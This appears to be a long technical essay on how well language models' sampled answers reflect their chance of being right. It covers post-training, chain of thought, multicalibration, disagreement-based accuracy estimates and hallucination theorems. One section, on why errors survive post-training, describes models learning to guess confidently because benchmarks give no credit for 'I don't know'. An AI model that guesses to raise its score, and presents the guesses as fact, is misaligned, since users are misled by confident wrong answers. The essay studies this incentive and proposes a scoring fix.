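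Model size also made little difference to calibration. Base models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, and across all the base models that answered directly, the more accurate ones did not have smaller calibration errors. Calibration is therefore a poor measure of how much a model knows. A weak model can be calibrated because its sampled answers vary widely on the many questions it gets wrong.

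### What post-training changes

The argument from training depends on the logarithmic penalty, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often answers are right. Most rewards work differently. Suppose answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B a 30% chance, and the model earns one point for a right answer. If it gives A with probability q, it earns on average

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

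This is highest at q = 1, so a model that learns from such a reward should always answer A. All 100 samples would then be A, which has a 70% chance of being right.

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. The clearest comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B. The first is the base model. The second had supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict example responses using the same logarithmic penalty as before. The third also had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated, as the theory would suggest.

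The 2025 version of the paper attributed the damage to reinforcement learning. The abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, attributes it more generally to ["instruction-tuning procedures"]. The theory gives no reason to expect harm from supervised fine-tuning alone.

The errors of about 0.95 in the table call for some caution because the answer format may have contributed to them. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so an error that large means the top answer was right on only about one question in twenty. The base versions of these models were calibrated on the same questions, and overconfidence alone would not explain the later versions' low accuracy. Some models, especially Qwen models, reasoned at length even when the prompt asked for a single word, and Nakkiran and colleagues excluded those responses. The errors of about 0.5 for full sentences are still very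 large.

### What chain of thought changes

A model that works through a hard problem usually can't predict its final answer until it has done the work. That is why the reasoning is useful, but the theory relies on the model being able to predict its own answer. When the base models in the table reasoned first, their errors rose from two or three points to 20 or more.

The base models were unexpectedly underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer after a chain of thought was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the samples because individual chains of thought went wrong in various ways. Someone who gave an answer a 60% chance of being right because 60% of the samples agreed on it would have trusted it too little.

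Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on competition maths. These results matter most to users, because most deployed models have had post-training and many of them reason before answering. Their calibration errors in the table were between 0.10 and 0.15, several times larger than for a base model answering directly but much smaller than for the same post-trained models without a chain of thought. Chain of thought therefore improved the post-trained models' calibration on this question set, although it badly damaged that of the base models.

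Higher accuracy may account for some of that improvement. If a model is overconfident throughout, its calibration error is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so the error can't exceed the share of questions it gets wrong. A model that gets 95% of the questions right can be overconfident by at most five points on average, even if all its samples agree on every question, including the ones it gets wrong. A small calibration error on an easy test is therefore weak evidence that the spread of answers would reveal a mistake.

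### Sampling from a distribution given in the prompt

A prompt can also specify how a model's answers should be distributed, for instance by asking it to choose heads 70% of the time. Researchers call a model calibrated in this sense if its samples match the requested probabilities. This measures whether the model follows an instruction, and no individual answer is right or wrong. A model that always answered factual questions correctly would be perfectly calibrated about facts, even if it chose heads every time when asked to do so 70% of the time.

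Early results on this second sense were poor. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024), Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues described someone taking a marble, without looking, from a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, when the correct value was about 50%.

Later work examined the mismatch seen with simulated coin tosses, where a model states the right probability but doesn't follow it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times, in separate calls, to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It chose A every time. When they swapped the two probabilities, it switched to B, so the instruction did affect its choice. When asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

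Total variation distance measures the mismatch as half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and actual probabilities. For the 70/30 choice that always came out as A, the distance is 0.3. Over five tasks, the distance averaged 0.52 when the prompt simply requested one sample. Changes to the prompt, such as naming the bias or having the model reason step by step, brought the average no lower than 0.43. When the model described the distribution instead of sampling from it, the average was 0.03.

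A higher temperature did not solve the problem. On some tasks, GPT-4o's top option was so much more probable than the next one that restoring a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the service allows at most 2.

Jang and colleagues also have good evidence that post-training makes this worse. In three model families, the average distance was about 0.2 for the base models and between 0.34 and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned ones. For OLMo-2, whose developers released the model at every stage, it grew each time:

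| Stage of OLMo-2 | Average distance from the requested distribution |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.32 |
| After DPO | 0.41 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.44 |

More training does not have this effect by itself. A version of Qwen2.5 that was trained further to predict text, mostly code, sampled slightly better than the base model. The researchers also took the difference between a base model's parameters and those of its tuned successor, and added a quarter of it to the base model, then half, and so on. Overall, the more they added, the further the samples were from the request.

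Supervised fine-tuning seems to affect the two senses of calibration differently. It made OLMo-2 worse at following a requested distribution, while the fine-tuned relative of Mistral-7B stayed fairly well calibrated about facts. These are different models, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to treat one kind of result as evidence for the other.

More recent models also have trouble following requested distributions. For *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), Gu, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect and told them to pick each with equal probability. An attacker who has watched the choices will attack the server that the model inspects least. If the probabilities were equal, the attack would succeed 75% of the time. It would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash, and 99.9% against Gemini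 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

They also looked at the probabilities inside smaller models. When asked for a random digit, the post-trained Qwen3-8B put 66% of its probability on one digit, while its base model gave every digit between about 5% and 14%. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions, with 1,000 separate requests for each, and ten of the models failed on all 15.

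### Training models to spread their answers

Fine-tuning can make a model's samples match a requested distribution more closely. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues fine-tuned 12 models on requests for random numbers from 24 types of distribution. They used two methods, one that taught the models the correct probability of each next token and one that trained them on numbers drawn from the requested distribution. Both typically cut the error by a factor of two to four, including on 12 types of distribution that were not in the training data. The models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city, but some became worse at arithmetic.

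Reinforcement learning can do it too, if the reward is right. The common method GRPO generates a group of responses to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Scoring the whole group on how well its spread matches the request does not work, because every response then gets the same score and none is above average. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, instead reward each response separately with

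2 × (requested probability of its answer − share of the other responses that give it).

If a model is asked for 70% heads but 90% of the other responses say heads, a heads response scores −0.4 and a tails response scores +0.4, so training shifts probability towards tails. In one example, a small Qwen model was supposed to choose heads 0.5% of the time. Training reduced its probability of heads from 67.8% to 4.1%, still about eight times the target. Larger models without this training were no better than the small one.

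Neither method gives a model information about which of its factual answers are likely to be wrong. A reward that does this has to depend on whether the answers are correct, like the one in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), by Yu, Niu and colleagues. They point out that the usual reward gives every wrong response zero, whether or not the wrong responses agree with each other, so a model can learn to repeat a single wrong answer. Their method adds a reward for right responses that agree with the rest of the group and for wrong responses that don't. If a response agrees with five of the seven others, it earns an extra 5/7 when it is right and 2/7 when it is wrong, before weighting.

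They trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on 10,000 questions and tested them on four question sets. These are the average calibration errors:

| Model family | Before this training | Reward for correctness only | With the added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |

The added reward helped all three. Rewarding correctness alone barely changed the averages, so a modest amount of reinforcement learning may do little further harm to a model that is already miscalibrated. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Nakkiran and colleagues, because confidence here depends on the whole spread of answers, not just the top answer's share. For example, a 70/20/10 split gives a confidence of about 45% rather than 70%.

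### The models people use

Even a well-calibrated base model is calibrated only at the right temperature. The training penalty applies to the model's unadjusted probabilities, which are used at temperature 1. A lower temperature usually gives the top answer a larger share of the samples without making it right more often, so a calibrated model would become overconfident. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) criticise the habit of fixing the temperature in advance when measuring confidence from samples, and propose adjusting it to improve calibration.

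A typical deployed model has had post-training, often reasons before it answers, and runs at settings that its user did not choose. Each of these can undo the base model's calibration, though the available measurements do not show that this always happens. The size and direction of the error depend on the questions. Post-trained Qwen3 models that reasoned first were off by 10 to 15 points on competition maths, and the same kind of model tended to err in the other direction on school maths.

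There is very little evidence about the newest models. The latest ones that Nakkiran and colleagues tested came out in 2025, and all of them have openly available parameters. The results for Gemini 3.5 Flash concern requested distributions and don't measure how often its common answers are right. Developers could measure calibration for their own models, but Hu and colleagues found no calibration metrics in their reports. Until someone measures it, a user of one of these models has no good reason to assume that an answer with 70% of the samples is right 70% of the time.

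## What calibration implies about one question and one answer

Suppose a model meets the first premise, so that over many questions, answers that make up 70% of the samples are right 70% of the time. That rate describes a set of questions, and it applies to answers whose share of the samples has been measured. A user who asks one question and receives one response hasn't measured that share.

### The forecaster who always gives the average

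If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, because rain follows 30% of the forecasts. But nobody could use these forecasts to decide which days to take an umbrella. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use a forecaster like this to show that calibration is only a minimal requirement.

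A second forecaster announces 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains as often as announced on both kinds of day. The average forecast is still 30% and calibration is still perfect, but these forecasts are useful.

A language model would resemble the first forecaster if its top answer made up the same share of its samples on every question, easy or obscure.

In practice, too, scores can be well calibrated yet barely separate good answers from bad ones. *HalluScan* (2026) compares methods that estimate the probability that a response is false. After a correction to its scores, the best-calibrated method was off by about 8 percentage points on average. But given a random pair of one false and one true response, it would have picked out the false one about 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Another method was off by 37 points but would have succeeded about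 64% of the time, so it would be more useful for deciding which responses to check.

### Which questions count as similar

If someone knows only that an answer makes up 70% of the samples and that the question was drawn at random from the tested set, the second premise is true by definition, and for them the answer has a 70% chance of being right. Most users know more than that, since they at least know what they asked.

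Take 1,000 questions on which the top answer has a 70% share. Half are about chemistry, where 450 of the 500 top answers are right, and half are about local history, where 250 are right. In total, 700 of the 1,000 are right, as calibration requires. Someone who asked about local history should still put the chance that the top answer is right at 50%.

Local history could be divided further, into questions about events before and after 1900, or about large and small towns. The questions in each narrower class are more like the user's, but there are fewer of them from which to measure a rate. The narrowest class contains only the user's question, and there the top answer is either right or wrong. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among these classes the reference class problem. A common rule is to use the narrowest class with reliable figures, but a question can belong to two such classes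 with different rates, neither of which contains the other.

The same problem arises in medicine. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, for example by 10 to 15 mmHg, and whose ranges are right for 95% of patients. If 5% of the patients are under 25, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and right for everyone else, so a 24-year-old could not rely on the 95% figure.

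### Calibration within groups

One response to this problem is to require calibration within groups as well as overall. For every group G in some chosen collection, and every confidence level t,

Pr(answer is correct | S = t, question is in G) = t.

In the example, a model that met this condition for chemistry and local history could not give its top answers in both subjects a 70% share. It would have to give its top chemistry answers 90% and its top history answers 50%, or distinguish between questions within each subject. Either change would make its confidence more informative.

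Meeting the condition for a few groups does not guarantee it where they overlap. Suppose there are equal numbers of questions in four categories, all with a 70% share for the top answer:

| | Asked in English | Asked in French |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry: top answers right | 90% | 50% |
| History: top answers right | 50% | 90% |

The model is calibrated on chemistry, history, English questions and French questions, since each row and column averages 70%. But someone who asks about chemistry in French has only a 50% chance of getting a right answer.

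Multicalibration deals with this by requiring calibration on a very large collection of overlapping groups. According to *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020), Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed how to achieve calibration on every group that a small circuit can identify from the input, which means that a fairly simple computation can decide whether a case belongs to the group. These groups could include chemistry questions in French, along with many that nobody thought to name.

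Zhao and colleagues note that an efficient general algorithm for computing this guarantee is unlikely to exist. The method also cannot protect a group defined by something absent from the input. If a model does badly on questions whose answers changed last month, and nothing in the questions shows the change, no grouping of the questions by their text will reveal the problem.

### Why guarantees stop short of the individual case

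Making the groups ever smaller does not produce a guarantee for each case. Barber and colleagues explain why for predictions like the doctor's. They distinguish a range that is right for 95% of patients on average from one that has a 95% chance of being right for each patient, given details such as age and symptoms. Conformal prediction, a standard method, achieves the first with almost no assumptions. It measures how far a model's predictions missed on earlier cases and makes the new range wide enough to have covered 95% of those misses.

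The second is impossible without further assumptions. Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman showed that any method that guarantees it for every possible population must produce ranges of infinite average length for almost every patient. The proof concerns features such as exact weight, on which no two patients match perfectly. Data from earlier patients therefore cannot rule out that people exactly like the new patient respond quite differently from people who are nearly like them, so only an unlimited range would be safe.

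A weaker guarantee is 95% accuracy within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients. One crude way to achieve it is to widen the ranges until they are right for 99.5% of all patients. Even if the remaining 0.5% all belonged to the same tenth of the population, only 5% of that group would get a wrong range. But such ranges are very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better if the guarantee must hold for every possible group of that size. More useful guarantees are possible when the groups are restricted, for example to patients who are similar to one another.

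Zhao and colleagues found that it is impossible even to check for individual calibration in an ordinary forecaster, meaning one that always gives the same forecast for the same input. Their argument again assumes that no input repeats exactly, so the data contain only one outcome per case, which is too little to show whether that outcome was certain or a matter of chance. For any test that such a forecaster sometimes passes, there is another possible world in which it is badly wrong about individuals and passes at least as often.

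These theorems do not apply directly to language models, because they are about predicting numbers, and a question to a chatbot is text that could in principle recur. The obstacle is much the same, however, because a new question is usually absent from the test set. Calibration on each individual question is also an extreme standard for factual questions. The capital of Australia is Canberra, with no element of chance, so the only correct forecast for that question alone gives Canberra 100%. A model that met this standard on every factual question would never be wrong. A forecast that is less than certain about a fact can be calibrated only as part of a set of questions.

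Zhao and colleagues found a way around their own result by making the forecaster random. Suppose a bank predicts the creditworthiness of an applicant whose true score is 600. An ordinary forecaster might predict 640 every time, while a randomised one might give a median forecast of 560 half the time and 640 the other half. Because the randomised forecaster does not consistently overrate anyone, applicants cannot profit by counting on being overrated. In a simulation, the bank did better with randomised forecasts when customers exploited its mistakes, but worse when customers applied at random, because the randomised forecasts were less precise.

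This guarantee is about the forecaster's random draws. Someone with one forecast does not know whether it is a high or low draw, and the guarantee no longer holds if many forecasts for the same applicant are averaged. The applicant told "640" is in much the same position as a user with one sampled answer.

### How often one sample is right

A guarantee about a set of samples can likewise leave a single sample uncertain. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) adapted conformal prediction to language models. Their method keeps sampling responses, discards those that are poor or too similar to earlier ones, and stops when a score suggests that the set contains at least one acceptable response. They set the thresholds using questions with known answers, so that the sets for new questions contain an acceptable response as often as promised. In their example, a model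 writes three reports on the same chest X-ray. The first two each include a finding that isn't there, and the third is acceptable. The set meets the requirement, but a doctor who picked one of the three reports at random would probably get a wrong one.

When a model's whole answer distribution is calibrated, we can calculate the chance that a single sample is right. For example, across all the questions on which the model answers A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, A is right on 60% of the questions, B on 30% and C on 10%.

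| Answer | Chance of drawing it | Chance that it is right | Chance of drawing it and being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

Multiplying the two chances is legitimate because the random draw depends only on the model's probabilities, and not on which answer happens to be true. In general, if the answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

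Pr(one sample is right) = p₁² + p₂² + … = Σp²

Pr(the most common answer is right) = max p.

Here the two chances are 46% and 60%. When there are only two possible answers, Σp² becomes p² + (1 − p)², the formula Vul and colleagues used for a person who decides from a single mental sample.

For a calibrated model, one sample is never more likely to be right than the most common answer. A sample's chance of being right is the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers. Replacing one factor in each square with the largest probability cannot decrease the sum, and the result is max p, the most common answer's chance of being right. The two chances are equal only if the model always gives the same answer or divides its samples evenly among several. If the top answer has 60% and the other 40% is scattered over a great many answers, a single sample is right only about 36% of the time, compared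 with 60% for the top answer.

When a model is miscalibrated, a random sample can be right more often than the most common answer. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, give the example of a model that predicts A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, when A is correct 70% of the time. The most common answer, B, is right 30% of the time. A random sample is right 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38% of the time, because it is sometimes A.

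Calibration of the top answer alone is not enough for the Σp² formula. It fixes how often A is right in the 60/30/10 case but leaves open what happens on the other 40% of questions:

| Right answer whenever A is wrong | Chance that one sample is right |
|---|---|
| Always B | 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48 |
| Always C | 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40 |
| Always something the model never gives | 0.36 |

The top answer is perfectly calibrated in every row. Nakkiran and colleagues tested only the top answer, so single samples may be right less often than Σp² implies, even from the base models that did well on their test.

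### Two samples agree as often as one is right

Suppose someone samples a second answer to the same question in a new conversation. For the 60/30/10 split, both answers are A with probability 0.36, B with probability 0.09 and C with probability 0.01, so they agree 46% of the time. If the distribution is calibrated, a single answer is also right 46% of the time.

Over a set of questions with this split, the true answer is A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, so it is distributed like another sample from the model. A response therefore matches the true answer as often as it matches a second response. Comparing two responses needs no answer key, so if calibration can be taken for granted, an overseer could estimate a model's accuracy on new questions by asking each one twice.

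Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found this pattern in image classifiers. They trained pairs of neural networks to sort small photographs into ten categories. When the two networks had different training photographs and different random starting values, a network was wrong on 33.6% of new photographs on average, and the two disagreed on 34.8%. When the networks saw the same photographs in a different order, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%. The error rate alone does not determine the disagreement rate. Two networks that are each wrong on a third of the photographs could make identical mistakes and never disagree, or make mistakes on entirely different photographs and disagree on two-thirds of them.

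Their theorem derives the equality from calibration. The proof is easy to follow for two categories, say cats and dogs. Take all the photographs that a share q of the trained networks would call a cat. Two networks picked at random disagree about such a photograph with probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

If the networks as a group are calibrated, a share q of these photographs really are cats, and a share 1 − q of the networks get those wrong. The remaining share, 1 − q, are dogs, and a share q of the networks get those wrong. The error rate is therefore also 2q(1 − q). This holds at every value of q, so it also holds for all the photographs together.

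The full theorem requires only that, when all the categories are pooled, a category that receives a share q is correct a proportion q of the time. This is a slightly weaker condition than calibration of the whole distribution. Jiang and colleagues point out that the result also applies to two random predictions from one calibrated network, as when someone samples a language model twice.

The equality holds on average, not for each photograph. The networks disagreed more often than they were wrong on many photographs and less often on many others, and these differences largely cancelled out. If a language model repeats a common misconception in every sample, its answers to that question agree perfectly but are all wrong.

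Kirsch and Gal argue that the theorem is less useful than it looks because it assumes a kind of calibration so strong that the conclusion follows almost immediately. Checking that assumption on new data also requires the correct labels, and anyone who has those can measure accuracy directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that calibration seems a safe assumption when the new data resemble the training data.

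Kirsch and Gal also trained 25 networks on the same kind of small photographs to test whether calibration stays constant. Calibration worsened as the networks disagreed more, even on data like those used in training, and was worse still on photographs from another source. It was therefore least reliable where a warning would be most useful. The error rate still rose almost in a straight line with disagreement, so disagreement predicted errors well even where the theorem could not explain why.

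### Easy questions, hard questions and a second sample

A second sample can also change what a user should believe about the first. Suppose a model gets equal numbers of easy and hard questions. It always answers the easy ones correctly. On each hard one, it gives one of five answers with equal probability, and only one of the five is right. The distribution is calibrated, because answers that make up 100% of the samples for a question are always right, and answers that make up 20% are right 20% of the time.

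A single sample is right with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If we ask each of 1,000 questions twice, both samples are right on the 500 easy questions. On the 500 hard questions, the two samples match 100 times, and both are right in 20 of those cases. They differ 400 times, and the first is right in 80 of those.

| | Second sample agrees | Second sample disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| First sample right | 520 | 80 |
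| First sample wrong | 80 | 320 |

Before seeing a second sample, a reasonable user gives the first answer a 60% chance of being right. That chance rises to 87% (520/600) if the second sample agrees and falls to 20% (80/400) if it disagrees.

If the model words every answer as plain fact, the user can learn none of this from the first response. A right answer to an easy question and a wrong answer to a hard one sound the same, and the user should give each a 60% chance of being right. The third premise fails completely, although the model is perfectly calibrated. A user who could recognise a hard question would do better than one who saw a second sample, because they would know immediately that the chance was 20%. That user would again be choosing a reference class, this time with their own knowledge.

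How much a second sample tells a user depends on how much the questions differ. Another calibrated model treats all questions alike, like the forecaster who announces the same chance of rain every day. It gives one answer 72.4% of the time and another 27.6%. A lone sample is again right 60% of the time, and two samples again agree 60% of the time. But agreement now raises the chance that the first sample is right only to 67%, and disagreement lowers it only to 50%. Both models have the same calibration, accuracy and rate of agreement, so these measures don't show how much a user would learn by asking again.

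### Why calibrated models produce false statements

In both examples, a calibrated model gets 40% of the questions wrong. A model that samples from a spread of answers must often be wrong, because at most one of several conflicting answers can be true. Kalai and Vempala proved a more general result, which holds even if all the training data is true.

Their theorem uses a different kind of calibration from the one discussed so far. It concerns statements that a model produces without any prompt, and it compares their probabilities with how often they occur in the kind of text the model learned from. Let g(y) be the probability that the model produces statement y, and p(y) the frequency of that statement in such text. The model is calibrated if, for every z, the statements with g(y) = z have an average frequency of z:

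average of p(y), over statements with g(y) = z, equals z.

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule could predict. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about what one particular woman ate for lunch on a certain day, where she ate it and why she chose it. They make these assumptions:

- Each document contains at most one such statement, and every statement in the training data is true.
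- The documents are independent draws from a source that does not change.
- False statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones.
- After training, every statement the model has not seen is equally likely to be true, and has the same expected frequency.

The argument begins with the Good–Turing estimate, an old method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds and 200 of them belong to species seen only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance (200/1,000) of belonging to a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the facts in the training data occur exactly once, about 20% of the facts in future text will be new to the model.

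A calibrated model must give unseen statements roughly as much probability as they have in real text, so at least about 20% of what it produces will be new. It has no means of telling the true unseen statements from the false ones, and nearly all of them are false. Nearly all of that 20% will therefore be false as well. With at least 99% probability,

rate of false statements ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n,

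where M is the number of facts that occur exactly once divided by n, the number of training documents. Suppose that M is 20%, the miscalibration is 2 percentage points, there are a million false statements for each true one, and the model learned from a million documents. Then at least 0.20 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 17%, of the statements it produces will be false.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If some people eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit and make better guesses about days it has not read about. Kalai and Vempala also prove versions that relax this assumption, with weaker bounds. The theorem does not explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or errors about facts that appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala expected most references to books and articles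 to appear there repeatedly, so invented references would need another explanation, such as a model's limited capacity.

The bound applies separately to each type of fact, so it gives users some guidance on reference classes. A question about a birthday that appeared once, in an obituary, belongs to a riskier class than one about Einstein's birthday, even if the model answers both in the same tone. Simulations support the main prediction. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that Miao and Kearns varied how much of the training data was new and found that false statements changed as the theorem predicts.

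Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough for a model to avoid falsehoods, though the theorem might suggest otherwise. They define innovation as producing statements that are absent from the training data, and they assume that true statements are rare and that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, a calibrated model with enough left to learn must innovate, and a model that innovates will, with high probability, produce falsehoods whether or not it is calibrated. A larger training set does not prevent this if the model continues to innovate. A model that only repeated its error-free training data would avoid falsehoods, but it would never produce anything new.

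### Why errors survive post-training

Real users ask questions, and a model can reply that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theory to include both. (A version appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.) They compare producing a valid response with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given response is valid. Any language model can do the second task, by accepting responses to which it gives more than a certain probability. On a test made up half of valid responses and half of random errors,

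error rate when answering ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − (valid responses / possible errors) − δ.

The middle ratio is small for birthdays because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The last term, δ, measures a mild form of miscalibration, the difference between the model's output and its training text at a single probability threshold. A model that can't tell right dates from wrong ones can't reliably produce right ones either.

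"Why Language Models Hallucinate" illustrates the problem with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, which was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn. Each response was just a date, as a correct one would have been, so only the disagreement between them revealed that the model was guessing.

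These errors are not inevitable. A program could answer only the questions covered by a database and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to the rest, and never be wrong. It would be miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, because its output would not match the frequencies in ordinary text. But it could still be perfectly calibrated in the sense that matters to a user, since every answer it gave would be right. The theorem therefore does not force a choice between well-calibrated answers and accurate ones.

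Post-training could teach a model to hold back when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that might be right then has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine were graded this way and one gave partial credit for "I don't know".

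The model with easy and hard questions has a strong incentive to guess. If it guesses on the hard questions, it scores 60% and gives false answers to 40% of all questions. If it says "I don't know" to them, it gives no false answers but scores only 50%, so a ranking by score places it below the model that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then earns on average

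p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point. The model that guesses would average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points per question, and the one that admits ignorance would still average 0.5.

The incentive is real, but the survey of tests does not measure how many of today's errors it causes. Developers can also train a model with rewards that differ from the scoring on public tests. If a model followed the proposed rule at t = 0.9, someone reading a single response could treat the fact that it answered as evidence that the answer was probably right.

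## Whether a model is an individual or a crowd

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one man's birthday, and the disagreement showed that it was guessing. It is harder to tell whether this information was present in any single run, meaning everything the model computes for one response, from the prompt to the last token. If every run contains the spread of answers, the model could in principle report it in a single response, but it could not if the spread exists only across the set of responses.

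### Two readings of the same responses

On the crowd reading, each run behaves like one poorly informed person. Something settles early on, such as which kind of writer the run imitates or which facts it happens to recall, and the answer follows from that. Call it z. If z occurs with probability w(z), the probability of answer a over many runs is

p(a) = Σ w(z) × p(a | z).

Each run contains its own z and nothing about the others. In the 70/20/10 example, seventy runs are like people who have heard only A, twenty are like people who have heard only B, and ten are like people who have heard only C.

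If the model is an individual, every run has access to the whole distribution of answers and outputs one draw from it. A run that answers C then also contains the information that C is rare.

Both readings predict the same distribution of responses, however many are sampled. The formula isn't evidence for the crowd reading either, because any distribution fits it if z is the answer itself. Evidence has to come from examining what happens inside the runs or from changing how they work.

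When an answer is a single token, the individual reading is true almost by definition, because a run that answers "C" has also computed the probabilities of A and B. Most answers are longer, and at each step the run computes probabilities only for the next token.

A model could have a definite distribution of answers without any single run containing a description of it. Similarly, in a Galton board, balls dropped from the same place bounce down through rows of pegs and form a bell curve at the bottom. The pegs determine that curve in advance, but nothing at the top of the board represents it.

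### Many confident writers

Language models learn from text by many people, most of whom wrote down one view and didn't mention the alternatives. Andreas (2022) built a toy version of this in *Language Models as Agent Models*, using an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and a third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article had a single author, and nothing in it showed which type had written it.

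A small neural network trained on 10,000 of these articles produced new ones, of which 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only an author who believed everything. Two samples could contradict each other even when each was internally consistent. Andreas argues that there is no reason to expect such a model as a whole to hold a belief about any proposition, because the beliefs belong to the authors it imitates.

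This looks like the crowd reading, but a run doesn't start by choosing an author. As Andreas points out, information about the speaker enters the text bit by bit, with each token drawn. An ideal imitator of many writers would compute

p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(writer | text so far) × p(next token | writer, text so far).

Suppose 70% of the relevant writers would answer A, 20% B and 10% C, and all of them begin with "The answer is". After those three words, a model that imitates these writers still gives the answers probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Once it has sampled "B", it imitates only the writers who believe B, and the rest of the response sounds as sure as they were. The imitator therefore fits the individual reading until it answers and the crowd reading afterwards.

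Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate a chatbot's lack of commitment with the game of 20 questions. The chatbot "thinks of" an object, and the user asks yes-or-no questions until they give up and ask what it was. If the user regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits every earlier answer. A person who had thought of a teapot would say "teapot" each time. Shanahan and colleagues describe the chatbot as keeping many possible characters in superposition, meaning a distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far. They add that it could commit itself by writing the object down in a hidden monologue, which is roughly what a chain of thought allows.

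Their account is mainly about base models. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a theory by Marks and colleagues in which post-training keeps the repertoire of characters but shifts most of the probability to one of them, the helpful assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a related view, in which post-training builds the assistant from fragments of many speakers. A persona in this sense is a stable set of traits, values and style, and one persona can still give two different birthdays for the same man. When a deployed model's samples differ on a fact, a change of persona is probably not the main reason.

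### A vote inside one run

More support for the crowd reading seems to come from chess. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked when a model that only imitates people can outperform all of them. If k players contribute equally, a model that fits their games perfectly plays each move y in position x with the average of their probabilities:

f(y | x) = (1/k) × Σ fᵢ(y | x).

At temperature 1, the model's expected result is therefore the average of the players' results, which can't be better than the best player's. At a temperature near zero, the model always plays the move with the highest average probability, in effect a vote. If 60 of 100 players would find the right move in some position and the other 40 would make various blunders, the model plays the right move 60% of the time at temperature 1 and every time at a temperature near zero.

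Zhang and colleagues trained small models on records of online games, leaving out players above a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. Their gains came from a few positions where the low temperature avoided serious blunders. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Its training games had less variety in common positions, so the stronger players' mistakes probably overlapped too much for a vote to cancel them out.

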